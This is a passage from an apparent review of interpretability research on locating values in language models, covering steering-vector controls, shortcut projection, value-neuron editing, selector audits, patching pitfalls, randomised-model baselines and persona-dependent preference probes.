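| A test of general ability | The intervention has broken the model | Abilities outside the test |
| Prompts not used for selection | The vector, layer or strength fits only the prompts that researchers used to choose it | Shortcuts that both sets of prompts share |
| Both signs of the intervention | Any disturbance pushes the score the same way | Tone, which can also go up or down |

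Raj combined most of these controls. He computed difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He chose a layer and strength for each vector on one set of two-option questions and tested them on new questions. The probability of the intended answer rose by 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second, so choosing the settings on the first set had not inflated the result.

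Raj compared these gains with three kinds of control vector: random directions of equal length, vectors built with random signs (as in Noël's control), and random directions scaled to disturb the model equally. The last kind is needed because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. He measured disturbance by the change in next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts. All three controls had average gains near zero.

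Random directions sometimes have a larger effect. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B against random directions, also with matched disturbance. The random directions produced 26.5% of the vector's effect on average. One possible reason is that Raj averaged over pushes towards and away from each behaviour, which would largely cancel out any drift that all disturbances cause.

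A vector could have a much larger effect than random directions and still encode only tone. Random directions are almost orthogonal to the tested vector, so they don't show whether directions more similar to it would have a similar effect. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the tested vector produced 73% of its effect. A warmth direction could easily be that close to a benevolence vector.

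Using both signs separates the part of an effect that depends on the direction from the part that any push might cause. If $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ are the changes in the score when researchers add and subtract the vector, then

$$\text{directional part} = \frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{2}, \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{\Delta_+ + \Delta_-}{2}$$

Luo and colleagues measured changes of +4.23 and −3.90, which gives a directional part of 4.07 and a common part of 0.17. Raj's hallucination vectors showed the opposite pattern in freely written answers. A judge model scored hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so the directional part was about zero. On another dataset, the same vectors had shifted two-option answers as intended in seven of eight conditions. Without a test that subtracted the vectors, the rise in hallucination might have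 looked like evidence that they worked in free text too.

The need to preserve a model's general ability limits how strongly researchers can steer it. Raj first allowed accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point on any of three benchmarks. Of the 24 settings chosen under this limit, only nine still moved the behaviour and met the limit on new questions, partly because ruling out a small loss takes many questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Under the looser limit, however, accuracy on mathematical word problems, which were not among the three benchmarks, fell by 10 points on average. This matters for values because a model that can no longer compare two options will choose more randomly, and its preference for the drive to hospital will seem to weaken.

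### Subtracting tone and wording from a value vector

None of these controls removes tone, so a researcher has to target it directly. In shortcut projection, the researcher builds a direction for each suspected shortcut, subtracts those directions from the value vector, and steers the model with what is left.

The shortcut directions come from pairs of texts in which the value plays no part. For tone, the researcher could compare warm and cold versions of the same weather report. For wording, the pairs could use "kind" in the sense of "type", and for answer format they could give the same answer as a list and as a paragraph. These directions may overlap, so the researcher first converts them into orthogonal unit vectors $\mathbf{q}_1, \dots, \mathbf{q}_k$ that span the same space. Otherwise the subtraction would count the overlap twice. The cleaned vector and the share of the effect that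 remains are

$$\mathbf{v}_\perp = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{q}_i)\,\mathbf{q}_i, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{\text{effect of } \mathbf{v}_\perp}{\text{effect of } \mathbf{v}}$$

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) subtracts twelve shortcut directions. Subtracting twelve random directions from a vector with 4,096 coordinates would remove, on average, only about 0.3% (12/4,096) of its squared length, so a large loss has to come from what the shortcut directions contain.

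Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested projection on a shortcut they had planted. They computed steering vectors for ten concepts, once from texts with a natural mix of topics and once from texts drawn about 90% from one group of topics. The skewed vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Projecting out the topic direction raised it to 0.583. Projection can therefore repair a contaminated vector when researchers know the shortcut and can label it, but with tone they have to guess which directions to build.

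#### A worked example

In the earlier three-coordinate model, the "benevolence" vector is (2, 3, 0), with entries for the welfare of others, warmth and family. Suppose each unit of welfare raises the probability of choosing the drive to hospital by 10 percentage points, and warmth has no effect on the choice. A judge model also rates how benevolent the answer is, and its rating rises by 0.5 for each unit of welfare and 0.4 for each unit of warmth.

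Steering with the full value vector raises the probability of the drive by 20 points and the rating by 2×0.5 + 3×0.4 = 2.2. The researcher then removes the tone direction computed from the weather reports, (0, 1, 0), which is pure warmth. A second researcher computes the tone direction from warm and cold replies to people in trouble, but the warm replies also offer more help, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its dot product with the value vector is 2×0.6 + 3×0.8 = 3.6, and subtracting 3.6 times the direction from the value vector leaves (−0.16, 0.12, 0).

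| Tone direction subtracted | Vector left | Change in probability of the drive | Change in the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3, 0) | +20 points | +2.2 |
| From weather reports | (2, 0, 0) | +20 points | +1.0 |
| From replies to people in trouble | (−0.16, 0.12, 0) | −1.6 points | −0.03 |

The weather reports give the right answer. After the projection, the vector keeps its whole effect on the choice but only 45% of its effect on the rating, because more than half of the effect on the rating came from warmth. The second researcher would conclude that the vector contained only tone, even though its welfare entry was 2. Warmth and helpfulness went together in that researcher's tone texts, so the projection removed both.

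Better tone texts would solve the problem here, but they would not if the model represents warmth and concern for others along overlapping directions, which is plausible because people who speak warmly often do help. Low retention is therefore ambiguous, while high retention is good evidence against the listed shortcuts. Steering with the tone direction alone is a useful check. The tone direction from the weather reports leaves the choice unchanged, while one unit of the other tone direction raises the probability of the drive by 6 points. If a tone direction changes choices, either it contains some of the value or the model's choices respond to tone.

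Researchers also have to decide whether to restore the vector's original length after the subtraction. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) restores the length of three empathy vectors after removing from each what it shares with the other two. The vectors had kept 86 to 95% of their length, so rescaling changed little. In the second researcher's case, the subtraction shortens the vector from 3.6 to 0.2. Restoring the full length would multiply what remains by 18 and lower the probability of the drive by 29 points, so the "benevolence" vector would seem to make the model selfish. Reporting the remaining length makes this error easy to spot.

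### Judging a claim about value neurons

Su and colleagues claim that their method, ValueLocate, locates neurons that control a model's values. For each of Schwartz's four groups of values, they asked GPT-4o for short descriptions of a person who holds those values and of a person with the opposite outlook, and told it to avoid the values' key words. They then gave the model under study a description followed by a question about an everyday dilemma.

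They counted a neuron as active on a prompt if its activations, summed over the tokens, were positive. If $p^+$ is the share of prompts with the value description on which the neuron is active, and $p^-$ the share with the opposite description, its selection score is

$$\delta = p^+ - p^-$$

A neuron counts as a value neuron if δ is above 3 percentage points, and as a neuron for the opposite outlook if δ is below −3. A neuron active on 52% of the value prompts and 48% of the opposite ones would qualify. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons qualified, most of them around layer 15 of 32.

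To strengthen the value, the researchers changed each neuron's activation *m* as follows, usually with γ = 2:

$$m' = \begin{cases} m\,(1+\gamma\delta) & \text{if } \delta \ge 0.03 \\ \min(0, m) & \text{if } \delta \le -0.03 \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two edits differ greatly in strength. A value neuron that barely qualifies has its activation multiplied by 1.06, while a neuron for the opposite outlook has any positive activation set to zero. Much of the effect may therefore come from suppressing the opposite neurons. Editing each group separately would show how much of it does.

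To weaken the value, the researchers swapped the two groups. They asked the model 100 questions per value group, without any description. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the answers expressed the values. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the same difference for neurons chosen by three methods developed for other purposes, such as finding neurons that store facts.

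| Value group | Strengthened | Weakened | Difference | Difference with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 | 2.47 | 1.80–2.07 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.55–1.80 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 | 2.29 | 1.57–1.85 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 2.40–2.58 |

The effects are large, and several controls support them. The effects reverse when the sign of the edit is reversed, and they grow with its strength. Editing 10 to 50 value neurons moved the scores steadily, while editing the same number of random neurons barely changed them. The 100 questions came from the same dataset as the prompts used to select the neurons, but scores on two other sets of value questions were nearly as high, so the effects aren't limited to that dataset.

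The random-neuron control has two possible weaknesses. Value neurons cluster in the middle layers, so random neurons from the whole model would differ from them in depth as well as in function. The strength of the edit also depends on δ, which is near zero for most neurons, so the comparison is fair only if the random neurons were edited as strongly as the value neurons. The check on general ability is also limited, because the researchers used ratings of text quality to choose the 3% threshold and acknowledge that they did not evaluate factual accuracy or reasoning.

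The larger problem is that the descriptions have more in common than the value. In the selection prompt, the model was instructed to forget who it was and adopt the described person's "tone and attitude" along with their perspective, so neurons for a register, a persona or role-play in general could pass the threshold. Neurons that respond to the description's typical vocabulary could also pass, because the activations include those on the description itself. Avoiding the key words does not exclude words such as "adventure" or "routine".

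The test prompts contained no description, so compliance with a request to express the value cannot explain the scores directly. Neurons that respond only to particular words in a prompt are also a weaker explanation, because they would have little to respond to. Register, persona and topic could still explain the scores, because an answer that sounds adventurous or talks about adventure could receive a high rating for openness to change whatever it recommends.

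Shortcut projection could test whether the edited neurons change the rating only through tone. Each neuron contributes a multiple of a fixed vector, so the edits at one layer add up to a single vector at each token. A researcher could remove the tone directions from that vector and measure how much of the change in rating remains.

### An audit of the methods that pick neurons

ValueLocate is one of many selectors, methods that rank parts of a model by their importance for something. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven selectors by deleting the parts they ranked, which were rows of the model's weight matrices. Each row computes one coordinate of its matrix's output. These rows are a broader category than the feed-forward neurons that Su and colleagues edited.

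The first test measured general importance. For each selector, the researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows and, separately, the highest-ranked 30%. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. If a selector is good, zeroing its lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and zeroing its highest-ranked rows should do a lot. They also checked whether each selector gave the same ranking with 8 sample texts as with 128, since researchers often take a stable ranking as a sign of quality.

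These are the results for five of the selectors on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 texts | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda (weights multiplied by typical input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
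| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Combined ranking of the previous two | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

The two most stable selectors did worst. Deleting the rows they ranked as unimportant made the model perform worse than guessing evenly among its roughly 128,000 tokens. The last three selectors, which use attribution to trace how much each row contributes to a chosen output, were far better at finding rows the model could do without. Finding the same neurons in every sample of a value study's data therefore shows only that the selector is consistent.

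The second test compared how well each selector identified rows whose deletion would make the model refuse harmful requests more often while still answering harmless ones. The attribution selectors succeeded on requests involving hate and crime. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose to 82–95%, while the model refused at most 8% of matched harmless requests. Selecting rows by average activation failed in all five categories of harm, and deleting random rows had only weak effects.

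Eswar and colleagues then ran the layer-matched control that would help with ValueLocate. In each layer, they deleted as many rows as relevance propagation had chosen, but picked them at random. Deleting the chosen rows gave refusal rates of 50 to 93%, depending on the category, while deleting random rows gave 0.3 to 27%. So the particular rows mattered, not only their depth. In the medical and legal categories, however, they had to delete about 10% of all rows, which ruined the model's general abilities, so a result that passes the random control can still be useless.

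The refusal measure can also confuse a value with its usual wording, because the selection score and the classifier that counted refusals both depend on typical phrases such as "Unfortunately". A model that had learned only these phrases could satisfy both. The effect also appeared on a separate benchmark with 45 categories of unsafe request, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

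The audit did not include ValueLocate, which compares activations between opposed prompts instead of averaging their size, so the failure of average activation is not direct evidence against it. The audit's result for two attribution selectors is more relevant. Both produced refusals, although their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3 to 6%. Many different sets of rows were enough to produce refusals, and the audit did not test whether any of them was necessary. ValueLocate's neurons may likewise be one of several sets that can change the ratings, since the three selectors that Su and colleagues used for comparison achieved 67 to 90% of its effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

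## How a successful intervention can still mislocate a value

An intervention can succeed without identifying where a model represents a value, because several different sets of neurons can change the model's value ratings. Researchers have documented several ways this happens, and most produce recognisable signs in a study's results.

### Different vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. For a small change to the hidden state **h**, the next-word scores **o** change almost linearly:

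$$\mathbf{o}(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) \approx \mathbf{o}(\mathbf{h}) + \alpha J\mathbf{v}$$

The matrix *J* gives the effect of each coordinate of the hidden state on each score. Suppose the later layers ignore some vector **n**, so that $J\mathbf{n} = 0$. Then for every number β,

$$J(\mathbf{v} + \beta\mathbf{n}) = J\mathbf{v} + \beta J\mathbf{n} = J\mathbf{v}$$

All these vectors steer the model in the same way, although they can point in very different directions. If **v** is a benevolence vector, the output gives no reason to prefer it to **v** + 10**n**.

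The algebra is correct, but *J* changes from prompt to prompt, and the argument works only if the later layers ignore the same vector on every prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found no direction in a late hidden state of GPT-2 Small that every later component ignores. Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for ignored directions by measuring how hidden states vary over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 dimensions varied by more than a small threshold. But adding a direction along which hidden states hardly vary can still have a strong effect, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the later layers ignore these directions.

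They also ran steering tests on five traits, including formality and sentiment, in this Llama model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and scored the text with classifiers. Adding a random orthogonal vector to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they counted a change as negligible.

This test is weaker than it seems because the sum still contains the whole steering vector. If **v** were the only direction that encodes formality, adding an irrelevant vector to it would give the same result. The experiment mostly repeats the random-direction control, in which random vectors usually do little. A stricter test would steer with a vector that has no component along **v**.

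The effects on the next-word scores also differed. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding an orthogonal vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved them further, by 57.8. But the replacement also removes the steering vector. If removing it and adding the random vector move the scores in roughly perpendicular directions, the expected distance is $\sqrt{43.7^2 + 40.9^2} \approx 59.9$ by Pythagoras's theorem. The larger distance therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the orthogonal vector.

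Another experiment compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component, the direction along which the same hidden states vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores of the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The negative cosine makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and the method could equally well have returned a vector with a cosine of +0.54. Two vectors that barely affect sentiment would also produce similar scores, so the comparison needs unsteered text as a baseline.

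In Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy experiment, directions only loosely aligned with their vector had most of its effect, which is better evidence that steering vectors are not unique. A researcher who finds several successful benevolence vectors can steer first with the part they share and then with the remainder of each. The angles between vectors for different values also need caution, because a vector trained only to produce value-laden outputs could steer well and still lack the relations to other values that Schwartz's circle predicts.

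### Patching can open an unused pathway

Patching can create a combination of activations that the model never produces if a researcher patches a single direction and leaves the rest of the component alone. This risk is easy to miss because patching copies only what the model computed on another prompt, which makes it look safer than steering. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden coordinates. For an input *x*, the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals *x*. The first coordinate doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect it if it were not always 0.

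Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in values from its run on 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second coordinates | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, $(1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, the two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). This difference comes entirely from the first coordinate, but the patch adds half of it to the second. The output then changes exactly as if the researcher had patched the third. In a value study, the first coordinate might track whether a text mentions charity, while the second could change the model's advice but never varies on ordinary prompts.

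Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model has to name Mary. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to the answer. Makelov and colleagues looked for one direction in that block and another in the hidden state after layer 8. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. The table shows the share of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed, so values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

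| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is whatever has no effect on the next step of the computation. For the hidden state, the researchers used the part that has no effect on three name-copying heads. The direction in the feed-forward block depends heavily on its disconnected part, and copying the whole block even strengthened the right answer slightly. The direction in the hidden state passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the hidden state, which all the information at that token must pass through.

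In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the small network's third coordinate, the supposed true location. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the true direction fails a check meant to expose false ones.

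The calculation leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction behaves in much the same way, since its output is 2.6 before rescaling and 5 after. Removing the disconnected part therefore does not distinguish the two directions in this network, and the objection holds. Comparing a direction with its whole component works better. If the first two coordinates form one component, copying both leaves the output at 1, so a direction inside that component should not be able to raise it to 5.

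Wu and colleagues also note that the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a task, so one that removes almost half of the preference matters. The two groups agree that such directions will be common in feed-forward blocks and disagree mainly about what to call them. Patching a single direction cannot establish whether the model uses the pathway on ordinary prompts, which a researcher needs to know to locate a value.

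Even in the hidden state, the trained direction had a larger effect than copying everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can outdo the whole. Let **Δ** be the difference between the two hidden states and **w** the rate at which the answer changes with each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a unit vector **d** has the effect

$$e(\mathbf{d}) = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta})$$

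The effects of a full set of orthogonal directions add up to $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, the effect of copying everything. One direction's effect can exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others is negative. With **Δ** = (1, 0) and **w** = (1, 1), the total is 1. The direction that bisects the angle between the two vectors has an effect of 1.21, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21.

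Distributed alignment search tends to pick such directions because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained on the last hidden state moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the full replacement, most of the excess disappeared. The problem is smaller for most value vectors because they are differences in means, which researchers compute without using the vectors' effects. It can return if researchers then choose the layer and strength that change the score most.

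### Knowing the location does not guarantee control

Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers where patching locates a fact do not predict where editing works. If those layers stored the fact, editing them should be the best way to change it.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on a method for editing facts, which changes a feed-forward block's output weights so that a chosen pattern of activations produces a chosen vector. They showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits closely resemble interventions on single directions. When they removed the disconnected part of those directions, the interventions had almost no effect. An edit can therefore work by opening a pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. Similarly, a researcher could edit a layer until the model gives charitable advice without having found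 where it represented charity before the edit.

The opposite can also happen. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions in which the model's only mistake is one wrong plus or minus sign. They used five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. At each layer, they measured how far the sign the model would write was ahead of the other sign. In 70 to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers.

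The researchers then identified the layers that contributed most to the lead and subtracted a "minus" direction there. On new errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus, this changed the sign in 4% to 93% of cases, though the 93% comes from only 14 errors. Random directions of equal size changed 1 of 923 signs across all the errors. Phi-4 had the most consistently late errors, at 97% for determinants and 100% for integration, but the intervention changed only about 4% of its signs on either task. The researchers had predicted this failure before testing the new errors.

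In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute to the sign, so removing a few contributions leaves the rest in place. Its lead was also much larger than in the other models. Adjusting the steering strength for each case changed about half of the signs, so Phi-4 resists the standard strength more than it resists steering in general. The measure of location is also coarse. Four of the five models showed the same late peak on simple subtraction problems, which they nearly always solved, so the measure could hardly have predicted which models would be easy to steer.

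Even where the intervention worked, the direction it subtracted represented "minus", whether or not a minus was right. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting it also spoiled 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants, but none of 72 correct plus signs. Without the correct solutions as a control, a researcher could have mistaken the direction for one that represents errors. A "benevolence" direction might similarly favour any option that mentions another person, including one that harms them. To test this, a researcher could steer the model on choices where the selfish option is the one that mentions someone else.

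### Neurons can respond to a style without producing it

Neurons that are more active when a model reads kind text do not necessarily help it write kind text. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) studied literary style by comparing GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on imitations by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 had significantly different average activations on the two texts. Removing 50 of the neurons in one layer that best distinguished them raised the literary style score of the model's writing from 0.793 to 0.997.

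This may be because some of the neurons detect the style without contributing to it, or respond to it by suppressing it. Enkhbayar also ranked neurons by the absolute size of the difference, so some of the 50 may have been more active on the imitations.

The evidence that removal improved the writing is weak. The style score combines short words, sentence length and commas, so damaged text could score well. The study also had no control in which random neurons were removed. Some removals lowered the score instead, by 13.4% for one neuron, 8% for five, and 20.7% for neurons across four layers. The paper is inconsistent about how well the neurons distinguish the texts, giving a largest effect size of 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. The study does not establish that literary neurons harm literary writing, but it illustrates why a difference in activation cannot replace an intervention.

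A similar study of benevolence neurons would need a layer-matched random control and a measure of the model's choices as well as its wording.

### Random networks can produce convincing explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the term "dead salmon" to methods that find an explanation in a network known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as one with random weights.

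The paper proposes running the same analysis on *B* randomised copies of the model. If *k* of them do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can be enough.

In one experiment, probes used the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They did better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly more accurate at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Their accuracy therefore could not show that training had produced the information they used. Random layers still pass on information about the words in a review, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about its sentiment. BERT may well represent sentiment in other ways too, and its advantage over the random copies grew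 in later layers.

The choice of what to randomise also matters. In a test with place names, researchers kept a small model's word embeddings (its starting vector for each token) and randomised only the later layers. A probe could already predict a place's coordinates fairly well from the embeddings, with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. A value study needs the same kind of comparison to separate what the model computes from what its vocabulary already contains.

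Interventions can also produce spurious findings. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's feed-forward block with random matrices, they still found a direction that changed the model's answers, and its effect was stronger than that of the direction they found in the original model. Beating a randomised model is only a minimum requirement, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same result in a trained model. For example, if two units are redundant, removal tests support both an account that mentions only the first unit and one that mentions only the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that switching on each unit separately, when both would normally be off, can rule out both accounts.

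### How to recognise the failures in a claim about a value

Suppose a study claims to have located benevolence in a model.

| What the study reports | What may have gone wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from different methods all raise the benevolence score but have low cosine similarity | The score does not determine a unique vector | Steer with the part they share, then with what remains of each |
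| A trained direction changes choices more than copying the whole component does | The patch opens an unused pathway, or training rewarded an exaggerated effect | Report the effect of the whole component, and train the direction to match it |
| Editing a layer makes answers more benevolent, and the editing success is the only evidence of location | The edit created a new pathway | Edit layers where patching found nothing |
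| Patching points clearly to a few layers, but steering there hardly changes any choices | Other layers carry the same information, or the preference is too strong for the dose | Intervene on the layers together, and adjust the strength to the size of the preference |
| Steering corrects selfish choices, with no results for choices that were already good | The direction represents something that selfish choices have in common, such as mentioning the speaker | Steer on good choices that share this property |
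| Neurons are more active on benevolent text, but removing them leaves the score unchanged or raises it | The neurons detect or suppress benevolent language, or the score is crude | Remove random neurons from the same layer, and measure choices |
| A probe or trained direction beats chance, with no untrained model for comparison | The method would find something similar in a random network | Repeat the whole analysis on copies with random weights |

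## Changing the persona and the instruction while tracking the preference

Steering and patching edit the model's hidden states while the prompt stays the same. Another test keeps the options fixed and changes the persona choosing between them, without editing the hidden states directly. If a component encodes how good an option is to the model, its reading for the drive to hospital should fall when the model takes on a character who would rather keep the restaurant booking. A component that only detects the topic of hospitals should give the same reading for both characters.

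If a component's reading follows the character's choices, the component is not a fixed topic detector. A reading that stays the same across characters is harder to interpret, because the model could first estimate how much each option helps someone and only later weigh that against other concerns. Kind and selfish characters both need that estimate, so a component that helps compute it would look like a topic detector even though the choice depends on it.

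Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They call a representation evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it encodes a property of the thing itself. For an ice cream, "good" is evaluative and "cold" is descriptive. They started from the models' choices, whereas most value vectors come from texts that express a value.

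### From choices to a preference vector

The researchers showed a model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. Their 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and they randomised which task came first. From the choices they computed a utility for every task with a Thurstonian model, which treats the appeal of task *i* on any one occasion as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The probability of choosing *i* over *j* is then

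$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1 and task *i* has a mean one unit higher, the model should choose it 76% of the time. The fitted utilities are the means that make the observed choices most likely.

Next, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the hidden state at the token that ends the user's turn. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On new tasks, its predictions had these correlations with the utilities:

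| Test tasks | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar topics | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Tasks on a topic left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

A probe could predict the utilities fairly well from topic alone, since the default assistant ranks requests for help with fraud near the bottom whatever their details. The researchers therefore trained a baseline probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a separate text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The probes on both language models outperformed this baseline, by a wider margin on topics the probes had not been trained on.

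The correlation on familiar topics is still weak evidence. When the researchers removed the preference vector from Gemma's hidden states and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the first, but its accuracy fell sharply on topics left out of training. So several directions contain enough topic information to predict preferences on familiar topics, and only the test on unfamiliar topics distinguishes the preference vector from them.

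The vector also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, although nobody trained it to do so. It may therefore represent something like general approval. The direction that Liga and colleagues computed from acceptable and unacceptable actions seemed to do the same. Even a perfect preference vector would show only how the model ranks the options overall, not whether that ranking is based on benevolence or any other single value.

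### Giving the model a cruel character

For the main test, Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. After each request, they inserted a response that fulfils it, as if the model had written it, and read the probe at the end of that response. They ran the test both without a persona prompt and with one describing a man who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The table gives Gemma's average probe score for the harmful versions minus its average for the harmless ones.

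| What produces the score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The requests and responses are identical in both columns, so a detector of harmful topics should have had the same sign in both. Adding a persona prompt is also not enough to reverse the sign. Under "Aura", a persona that believes it has its own experiences but has no preference for harm, the difference shrank but stayed negative.

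On the same conversations, including the description of the cruel man, the encoder's difference shrank by about two thirds, so part of the shift is available from the text. The encoder's difference also reversed sign for true and false statements under an instruction to lie, so a stronger encoder might reverse it here as well. The reversal is good evidence that the vector's reading depends on the character's preferences, but a model that merely understood the character could produce it too, since any careful reader of the prompt could work out what this man would enjoy.

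The reversal is also less general than the table suggests. It appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the difference shrank but did not change sign. This is weak evidence because Aura also shrank the difference. The results for other subjects were mixed. In Gemma, a persona who lies compulsively reversed the vector's separation of true from false statements, from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations, while the changes in Qwen were smaller. For political statements, the separation clearly reversed between a Democrat and a Republican persona in Qwen but not in Gemma.

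Smaller edits to the prompt gave more consistent results. The researchers added sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". On tasks about the subjects named in these sentences, changes in the probe's scores and changes in the models' choices correlated at about 0.95. In a stricter test, the researchers wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, so that the person was either fascinated by a subject or bored by it. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest difference in score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

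These edits control for the cue word, because "cheese" appears in both versions. A component that responded only to the word, or to any task the prompt made prominent, would react the same way to love and to hate.

### Steering the choice between two tasks

To test whether the vector can affect choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the hidden states at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. They did this in layer 23 of Gemma, at strengths of up to 6% of the average hidden state's length. The probability of choosing a given task went from about 0.01 when they subtracted the vector at that task's tokens to about 0.99 when they added it. Random directions of equal size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large does not depend on the exact limit.

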